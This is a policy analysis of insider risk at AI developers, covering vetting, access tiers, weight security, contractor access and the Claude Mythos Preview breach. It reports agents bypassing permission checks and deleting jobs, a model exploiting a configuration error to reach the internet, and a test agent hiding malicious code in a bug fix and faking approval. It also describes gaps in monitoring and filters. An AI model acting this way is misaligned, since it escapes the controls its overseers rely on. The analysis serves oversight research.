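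The rate of 1 in 1,700 is far too high to apply elsewhere, because it comes from a single group included in the table only because an attack came from it.

Counting every approved pathogen worker is fairer and gives a rate of 1 in 250,000, slightly below the break-even rate of 1 in 200,000. But that estimate is based on a single event, so its standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 45,000. If a fifth of attempts succeed, the estimate becomes 1 attempt a year per 50,000 people, with a range from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000. The break-even rate for attempts, 1 in 40,000, is well inside that range.

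The period also starts with the attack, which inflates the rate. From 2002 on, there were no attacks in about 240,000 person-years. That is weak evidence that the newer screening works, because at the break-even rate there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing none.

The anthrax letters also killed five people. The example compared misuse with misalignment that does the same amount of harm, and AI developers worry about much greater harm than the letters caused. No insider at a biodefence or nuclear weapons laboratory is known to have killed people on that larger scale. Counting only catastrophes on that scale therefore gives zero, which lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

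Spying was far more common than attack, at least at Los Alamos during the war. Conditions there were unusual because the laboratory hired in a hurry, the Soviet Union was an ally, and many scientists sympathised with it. Still, the rate of spying was about a hundred times the break-even figure, and stealing a model's weights for a foreign state is much more like Fuchs's spying than Ivins's attack.

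The record does not clearly show whether insider misuse or misalignment is the greater risk. The best estimate of the rate of violent attacks by screened staff is close to the break-even rate, at which the two risks are equal, but it could be several times too low or forty times too high. The break-even rate is no more certain. A different guess about misalignment moved it to 1 in 400,000, and at that rate the same record would make insider misuse the larger risk.

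### Where the comparison with AI fails

Uranium is hard to steal in large quantities. Smirnov made more than two dozen thefts and got about a twelfth of the amount that the Russian conspirators tried to take in 1998, which Bunn and Sagan describe as potentially enough for a bomb. Model weights are more like the data on Lee's tapes. A thief needs only one successful copy to get everything, and nothing is missing afterwards because the original stays in place. A large model's files are big, though, so a security team can watch for large transfers out.

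An insider can also misuse a model without taking anything. Ivins, if he was the culprit, had to grow spores, dry them and carry them out of a secure building. An employee of an AI company could ask the model for help at their desk during normal work. But the company can keep a complete transcript of the request. The FBI had door records showing that Ivins was in the laboratory at night, but it had to infer what he did there.

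Commercial pressure is another difference. A military commander can order drug tests, read medical files and reassign people by the thousand. An AI company that tried this would lose some of its scarce researchers to rivals. It also has deadlines to meet, and Bunn and Sagan found managers bending security rules to meet deadlines even at nuclear sites. But commercial practices can also help security. Investigators thought it nearly impossible that anyone at the commercial laboratory had made the anthrax powder, partly because the company billed every minute of laboratory time to a client and researchers worked side by side.

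Skill is the difference that changes the estimate most. When investigators asked one expert who else could have made such pure spores, he could name only about 12 researchers. Almost everyone else with access lacked the skill to carry out the attack, so their good record is not evidence of good intentions. A model that supplied the missing skill would remove that protection.

In the table, the rate among people with the skill is 1 in 25,000. If people without the skill are equally willing to attack, and a model makes them equally able, that rate applies to everyone with access. A company with 2,000 users would then have 0.08 successful attacks a year, the same as in the earlier invented case of riskier staff, where misuse became a greater risk than misalignment.

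This overstates the danger in biology, where an employee would still need a laboratory and a pathogen. It may be closer to the truth for hacking, which an AI agent can do itself. Staff at biodefence laboratories had the pathogens but mostly lacked the skill, so their record is a poor guide to how employees with both would behave.

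## How do AI developers vet staff and limit access to their strongest models?

AI developers publish a fair amount about how they protect model weights and monitor AI agents, but very little about how they vet the people who use their strongest models. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence that these people are carefully selected, and somewhat more evidence that companies restrict what they can do.

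### What developers publish

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what its background checks cover, whether it repeats them after hiring, or how many people it turns away. An ordinary American employment check covers criminal records, past jobs and degrees, but not medical history. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers, according to The Next Web.

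The companies say more about access by role. OpenAI gives staff access to its training systems and most valuable research secrets only if their work requires it. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that unreleased weights are the most important thing to protect and that more than one person must approve access to the storage that holds them. Anthropic announced a similar two-person rule in May 2025, along with limits on how much data can leave the systems where the weights are kept. These rules make theft harder, but they don't stop an employee with ordinary access from asking the model for help with something harmful.

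Logging is the main defence against that employee, and Anthropic's has had large gaps. Early in 2026, its automated monitoring of its coding tool covered at least 10% of prompts for most employees, according to the newsletter SavvyMonk, and nobody had tested the monitoring system from end to end. These details come from Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which excluded threats that depend on people deliberately doing harm.

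Monitoring had expanded by August, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident the monitoring missed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

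Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An employee who did so on purpose would be a harder problem. Monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all work on the sensitive computers.

Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, according to its scaling policy. AI would search these logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".

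No developer seems to publish how many people can use a helpful-only version of its models, who approves their access, or whether that access expires. This is a serious omission because those people face the fewest obstacles to misuse.

### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND grades AI developers' security by the strongest attacker they could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

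| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security levels first include insiders at SL3, but an employee working for a state belongs with the attackers at SL4 or SL5, because the state supplies the skill and money. RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people who can access the weights, and running a programme to detect malicious insiders.

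The levels concern theft only, so even a company at SL5 could have an employee who misuses the model without taking the weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, for models that could help people make biological weapons, does not protect against every type of insider that SL3 does. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state, and called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed, pointing out that the new exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, who might be a large share of the staff.

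Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with" RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate top research teams. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. For models that could automate top research teams, Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research but does not specify a RAND level. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

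No leading developer seems to have said publicly that it meets SL4. Internal research models are the ones approaching these capability thresholds, so companies may well cross them before they have the recommended security.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't seem to have said who holds the key or who could approve using the model again.

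OpenAI then tightened the rules for Astra, which it had not yet released. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, promised stronger encryption of the weights and tighter limits on network and tool access. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard. The rating mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model rated "High", but requires them during development too for a model rated "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it.

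OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company reduced "standing privileges", permissions that a person or program holds all the time instead of for one task. This is one of the few changes that would hinder a malicious employee as much as a model. Another is tighter control over who can access the weights, which OpenAI announced later that month, along with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

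Even with the new measures in place, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, though this time monitors caught it. OpenAI responded by pausing training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use involving tools, and a model had to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside the research systems. It had also built a way to cut off a model's output quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. If that system fails, the models stop too.

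OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The heading for internal deployment mentions testing alignment and monitoring behaviour, and misuse appears only in the heading for external deployment. These procedures roughly reflect the view that misalignment is the main internal risk. That is a natural response to a summer in which models did the damage, but OpenAI's published changes don't explain how it would notice an employee using a well-behaved model for a terrible purpose.

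### An example of access tiers

A company can give each employee only the version of a model that their job requires. The example below uses the company from the earlier misuse calculation, with 2,000 users of an internal research model. All the figures are invented except the share of computing used for monitoring, which is OpenAI's estimate.

| Tier | People | Conditions | Cost in research speed |
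|---|---|---|---|
| Use the filtered model | 1,850 | Ordinary hiring check | 2 minutes per person a day, from wrongly blocked requests |
| Use it with one filter off, such as the one on hacking | 100 | Manager's approval, renewed every three months | A day's wait for each application |
| Use the helpful-only version | 30 | Two approvals for each project; isolated computers | Two days' wait for each project, and no internet |
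| Train or change the weights | 20 | A second person approves each run; nobody can copy the weights out | 45 minutes per person a day |
| Read the logs | 10 of the 1,850 | No power to delete logs, and no access to the unfiltered versions | Monitoring uses about 20% of the computing it monitors |

Two minutes a day across 1,850 people adds up to about 62 hours of lost work a day. The two-person rule for changing the weights takes its 20 users 15 hours in total. A company might therefore save more time by improving its filters than by dropping the two-person rule, which protects much more.

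The tiers also lower the expected number of successful misuses. In the earlier case of riskier staff, 1 in 5,000 attempted serious harm each year and everyone had a 20% chance of success, giving 0.08 expected successes a year. Suppose the filters cut the chance of success to 1%, as for the public product, and people with one filter off have a 5% chance. The first tier then contributes 0.0037 expected successes a year, the second 0.001, and the 50 people in the next two tiers, who still have a 20% chance, 0.002. The total of 0.0067 is below the 0.01 assumed for misalignment, so limiting who can use which version makes misalignment the larger risk again, even though the staff are no less risky.

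This works only if the people in the top tiers are no more dangerous than their colleagues. Those are the people a foreign state would want to recruit. If 1 in 500 of them attempted harm each year, the total would rise to about 0.025, two and a half times the figure for misalignment. But thorough vetting becomes practical when it covers only 50 people. A programme that removed 4% of them each year, as the Pentagon's reliability programme for nuclear staff did, would move two people to other work, compared with 80 if it covered 2,000.

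The delays would also slow safety research, because many of the people who need a helpful-only version are testing what the model can do. OpenAI faced a similar problem in August, when a significant share of its research jobs were still on hold, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. In a separate case, OpenAI resumed limited internal use of a model that had broken safety rules. It made the first version of its controls deliberately strict and later loosened it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

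### Clearances, foreign staff and privacy

Governments can vet people more thoroughly than companies can. A clearance investigation may include checks of intelligence records and foreign contacts, as well as interviews with neighbours, and lying to the investigators is a crime. Such vetting would help most against an employee working for a foreign state, whom an ordinary hiring check is unlikely to catch.

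A clearance can take months, though, and the United States normally grants one only to citizens. Requiring clearances also gives the government a say in who works on the strongest models, which is a drawback for anyone who worries that a government might misuse them. Clearances can also fail, as they did with Fuchs and Ivins. The most reasonable compromise is probably to seek government help in vetting the few people who can change or copy the weights, and to rely on company checks and logging for everyone else.

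Restricting the strongest models to citizens would exclude much of the workforce. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"), so the company may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. In January 2025 the government added the weights of the most capable closed models to its control list, but four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

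A state can pressure an employee whose family lives there, so a company has some reason to consider foreign ties. But nationality alone is a poor guide to risk. Ivins and the FBI spy Robert Hanssen were both born in America. Many Asian American scientists saw the case of Wen Ho Lee as ethnic profiling, and it suggests the harm that careless suspicion can do. Access limits that apply to everyone in a tier avoid most of this problem.

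Logging every prompt also applies to everyone, but it intrudes on privacy, because staff who use a model all day will ask it about their health, pay and managers. Having AI read the logs and show people only suspicious sessions would reduce the intrusion, but it depends on a model that may be misaligned. Complete logs could also undermine whistleblowing. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, but an employee who drafted such a report with Claude would leave a copy where the company could find it.

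### Who watches the executives?

Anthropic has not committed to the controls on chief executives that it recommends to the industry. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the assessment afterwards and have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are already creating.

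Anthropic's staff can send complaints to more than one person, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a board member. The policy has no such rule for a complaint about the chief executive, though the board gets a quarterly summary of all reports. An outside firm reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review would not necessarily reveal what an executive had asked a model to do.

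At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. This kind of oversight relies on what management reports, so it is weak against a manager who hides something.

An executive may be able to replace the second person in a two-person rule. A company could add a stronger safeguard by sending a copy of the logs for its helpful-only versions to a board committee or an outside auditor whom the chief executive cannot replace. No developer seems to have announced that it does this.

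### Treating models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, by researchers at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes extending the US government's insider-risk programmes to the AI models that agencies use. These programmes look for people who might leak, steal or sabotage. Most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they don't naturally cover a model, even one with access to classified networks.

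The government's definition of insider risk includes harm that an insider causes "unwittingly". Applied to models, it would cover honest mistakes, which Anthropic excludes from its definition of misalignment. A developer using the government's definition could treat the agent that deleted its colleagues' jobs as a security problem without first settling whether the agent was misaligned or careless.

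The memorandum recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls to limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. It also recommends that agencies decide in advance which behaviour should lead them to revoke a model's access, and hold a formal review when that behaviour appears. One precedent is the government's move to check the records of cleared staff continuously instead of every few years.

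The proposal addresses government agencies and their contractors, but an AI company could adopt most of it. The company could not treat people and models the same way in every respect.

| Measure | Against a malicious employee | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Some use | None, as a new model has no past to check |
| Testing in staged situations | Hard to do with people | Useful unless the model recognises the test |
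| Logging prompts and actions | Useful if monitors look for harmful requests | Useful if monitors look for harmful conduct |
| Fewer standing permissions | Useful | Useful |
| A second approver | Useful unless the two conspire | Useful if the approver is a person, weak if it is a copy of the same model |
| Filters on hacking and biology | Useful | Useful against hacking, little use against sabotage |
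| Isolated computers | Little use if the person only wants advice | Useful |
| Threat of dismissal or prison | Some use | Probably none |
| Retraining | Little use | Useful if the developer knows the fault |

A company with a limited budget should probably start with permissions and logs, which work against both, provided that its monitors look for both.

A model is easier to test than a person. A company can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it any access, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. The memorandum acknowledges that misbehaviour in such tests doesn't prove that a model would misbehave in real work.

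Withdrawing access is harder. An agency that suspends one analyst can carry on with the others, but if it suspends a model because one copy did something disqualifying, it should logically suspend every copy. Managers at an AI company that relies on the model would therefore have a strong incentive to decide that the behaviour was not disqualifying.

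## How do people outside the company get access to restricted models?

Many people outside a developer use its strongest models before the public can, often with fewer safeguards. Contractors rate the models' answers, and the developer trains on those ratings. Some contractors also red-team the models, which means trying to make them misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. Outside testers look for dangerous abilities, cloud companies own many of the computers the models run on, and selected customers and governments get early access.

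Claude Mythos Preview shows how many outsiders can have access to a restricted model. Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight large companies in the programme, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations. The US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly had access too, and the Treasury wanted it. If each of the roughly 48 organisations gave 100 people access, the model would have had about 4,800 users outside Anthropic.

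Governments may use a model where its developer cannot monitor it. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an American official said a Mythos model found weaknesses in classified systems during an authorised exercise. Anthropic is unlikely to see full logs of such work.

Outside testing can also spread the risk of misalignment. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, several models attempted one challenge 122 times in late July. According to the security blog rud.is, agents took 19 actions against real targets in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it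 published its August risk rating.

### The breach of Claude Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to it on the day of the announcement. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's login with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, and guessed where Anthropic had put the new model.

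Bloomberg learned of this from a person familiar with the group, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group had used the model regularly since 7 April but had avoided using it for hacking, reportedly to escape detection. The person also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread further.

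*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, reported that three people had gained access to the model and that Anthropic had revoked it. The bulletin relies on press reports for this number and gives the wrong release date for the model, so its count may not be reliable.

This was probably the breach described in Anthropic's August report, in which contractors got hold of a key to its models. The dates fit, though Anthropic does not seem to have linked the two accounts publicly. If these were separate breaches, contractors' access led to two in about a month.

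Anthropic says that it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took weights or customer data. The group's reported caution suggests that monitoring for hacking deters some people, but a foreign intelligence service could be just as cautious and much more patient.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone used the contractors' key for biological weapons. He worries much more about distillation, or training another model on the restricted model's answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for two weeks, so collecting that many would have taken about 700 transcripts a day, which a simple program could do. Outsiders could therefore copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

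Mythos Preview was in restricted release, not internal-only. Anthropic had built ways for outsiders to use it, and the group misused one of them. A model that only employees can reach has no such route. The claim about other unreleased models would matter more here, since some of them might have been internal-only, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

The case is better evidence about restricted release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. That is a guess, but a state could easily have copied such a simple method.

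### Eleven months without filters

The gap in the biological weapons filters on contractors' exchanges lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with such filters, until April 2026. It affected about 133 million exchanges, and most of the 50,000 contractors involved could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The internal-use setting that caused the gap turned off the filters' logging as well as their blocking, so no one received alerts that might have revealed the problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. Anthropic also wrote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

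After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, and most of the conversations were short.

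This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about an attacker who took a red-teaming job, because staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If a tenth of the 378 had been suspicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of missing them all. If only two or three had been suspicious, the sample could easily have missed them. Reading more might not have settled the matter, since red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are the most relevant to misuse by employees.

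The argument about short conversations also has a weakness. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so a determined person could have spread a project over many short conversations. Mowshowitz adds that one exchange might be enough for someone stuck on a single step.

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has now corrected that rating to low because the February assessment did not consider the contractors' platforms. This correction is separate from the change in its misalignment rating. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

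Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had none. The blog rud.is argues that an eleven-month gap that also disabled its own logging cannot be minor, whatever the outcome. The Next Web considers the gap the most serious disclosure in the August report.

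Outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's outside assessment of the August report, but it covers only the misalignment section and relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Before the gap was public, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, had already noted that these reports rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic did choose to publish the failure, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. Its rivals have published nothing comparable, but that is only weak evidence that their contractors' platforms are safer.

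### What each group adds to the sum

The earlier misuse example assumed that 2,000 employees had a 20% chance of success and that misalignment had an expected rate of 0.01 a year. The table adds the people in each outside group to that example, one group at a time. The contractor figure comes from Anthropic, and the others are invented.

| Group | People added | Total with access | Who chooses the individuals | Yearly attempt rate at which misuse equals misalignment |
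|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,000 | 2,000 | The developer | 1 in 40,000 |
| Outside testers | 100 | 2,100 | The testing body | 1 in 42,000 |
| Cloud companies' staff | 400 | 2,500 | The cloud company | 1 in 50,000 |
| Government users | 500 | 3,000 | The agency | 1 in 60,000 |
| Customers' staff | 5,000 | 8,000 | Each customer | 1 in 160,000 |
| Contractors who rate answers | 50,000 | 58,000 | Vendors | 1 in 1.16 million |

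If all 58,000 people attempted harm as rarely as the public in the example (1 in 10 million a year), we would expect about 0.001 successful misuses a year, a ninth of the figure for misalignment. The rough estimate from laboratories that handle pathogens is higher, at 1 attempt a year per 50,000 people. At that rate, the employees alone would produce 0.008 successes a year, just under the figure for misalignment, and all 58,000 people would produce 0.23, or 23 times the figure for misalignment.

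The groups also differ in what they can do. A contractor who can only chat with a model will find it harder to launch a cyberattack than a customer whose agents have tools. If filters cut contractors' chance of success from 20% to 1%, the 50,000 contractors would add as much risk as 2,500 would without filters, and the break-even rate would rise from 1 in 1.16 million to 1 in 210,000.

Of the people with access to a restricted model, the developer selects only its own employees. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to relax safeguards for some partners after judging how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use would be. This vetting assesses an organisation, which then decides which of its people get access. An attacker can look for the vendor or customer with the weakest hiring checks.

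The developer may not be able to monitor these people either. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or weapons project can consist of requests that each look harmless. It says it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Keeping data would help against misuse by outsiders in general, but highly regulated customers may object.

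Most of these rows do not apply to a truly internal-only model. The developer still has to decide whether contractors will rate the model's answers and whether testers may examine it. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether any contractors used Model 2. If any did, a count of employees would understate how many people had access.

### Getting in without an account

Even if only employees can use a model, outsiders may be able to influence it by planting instructions in a web page or file that an agent running on the model will read. This attack, called prompt injection, could in principle make an unfiltered agent with internet access do what an outsider wants.

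Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. According to rud.is, its most interesting argument is economic. Anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could already be using them for free computing, which is easier and more profitable, and no large operation of that kind seems to exist. The argument works well against mass hijacking but applies less to an attacker who wants to direct one particular agent once and has no reason to advertise success.

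Theft of the weights would end a model's internal-only status. The thief could pass copies to others, and the developer could no longer restrict access or know how many people had it. Anthropic's security standard does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and the company says no leading developer can yet stop those attackers. Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights but withholds its caveats about six of them. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it makes other routes, such as distillation and fraudulent accounts, harder.

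## Why do research models become public products?

Internal models reach outsiders far more often because their developer starts selling them than because someone steals them. Anthropic put a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview on general sale 15 weeks after its own staff began using Mythos Preview. The argument that misalignment is the main risk depends on few people having access to the model, so it matters how long a developer keeps each model to itself.

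### Revenue, commitments and rivals

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the accounts it had to publish show how much it depends on selling its models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, about 12 times that of a year earlier. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing that it had rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also took $2 billion of accounting charges for matching its employees' donations.

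Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue like the last one would bring in roughly the same amount, about $68 billion.

Anthropic could afford to hold one model back for a few months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Holding models back more generally would be harder, because the company's long-term commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. It can meet them comfortably only if it sells much more than it does now.

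Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 of them pay more than $10 million a year. Customers that large can compare suppliers, and price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Rivals catch up quickly. In Anthropic's own comparison on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. Fable 5.1 was ten weeks old at the time. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 69.9%. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 internal, the company's best score on this test would have been 62.3%, from Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. One benchmark is a narrow basis for judging a product, but customers and journalists read these tables.

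The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without similar safeguards. A developer that expects this has less reason to think withholding a model will prevent misuse for long, and it knows the model will soon be worth less.

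The new shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. But shareholders can sell their shares, and Anthropic may need to raise money again.

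Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. The newsletter *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, and that the February 2026 version replaced this with goals that the company grades itself against. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

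Liability for a catastrophe restrains a company much less than the full cost of the harm would, because bankruptcy can cost its shareholders no more than they invested. Everybody else would bear the rest of the harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an event.

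### The incentive to withhold

Stix and colleagues expected strong pressure to keep research models internal. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, a developer with hundreds of researchers could gain the equivalent of tens of millions. The revenue from selling access might then seem small compared with the value of faster research, especially to a company that wants to be first to build AI with human-level abilities.

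Withholding the model also keeps competitors from using it, and a developer may stay quiet about what its model can do so that rivals don't speed up in response.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had little evidence of such behaviour. Besides GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, they cited Voice Engine, a voice-imitation system that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and kept internal for more than a year. They also cited an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. These cases show that developers sometimes hold models back, but not that they do so to speed up research. The stated reason for holding back Voice Engine was caution.

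The incentive to keep models for internal research is probably stronger now. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach what its scaling policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz thinks the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. The shortage of chips adds to the pressure, because a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments, and Anthropic is already paying extra for chips at short notice.

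A developer that sells a model can still use it for research, and the sales help pay for the computing. It gives up exclusive use, which matters little when competitors will have something similar in a few months, but a great deal when the company is far ahead. So the current practice of selling nearly every model is weak evidence about what a company with a lead of a year or two would do.

### Five routes out

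A research model can reach outsiders without the developer ever announcing that it has released a research model.

| Route | Example | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | The same model behind filters |
| Release to approved organisations | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | The same model with some filters lifted |
| A product built on the model | Claude Security, which Mythos 5.1 powers | The model's work on one kind of task |
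| A model trained on its outputs | Models trained on data that an internal model generated | Some of its abilities |
| A later model from the same line | Fable 5.2, after Fable 5.1 | Similar or greater abilities |

The table suggests an objection to the idea of an internal-only model. If a product runs on the same weights as the research model, outsiders have access to the same capability, and only safeguards prevent them from using it dangerously. The number of people with access should then include the product's customers, which raises it from thousands to millions.

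The objection is strongest when the product shares the research model's weights, because the knowledge is already in them and a filter can only hide it. If the developer instead trains a smaller model on the research model's answers, it can leave out the answers about pathogens, so the smaller model may inherit the coding ability with less of the danger.

If Anthropic trains its products on data that Model 2 generates, some of Model 2's abilities will reach the public even if the model itself is never sold, and some of its faults might too.

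### How Mythos reached the public

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Selected partners get access through Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anyone can use Claude Fable 5; Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend both models |
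| 1 July | Both models return |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 replace them |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follow |

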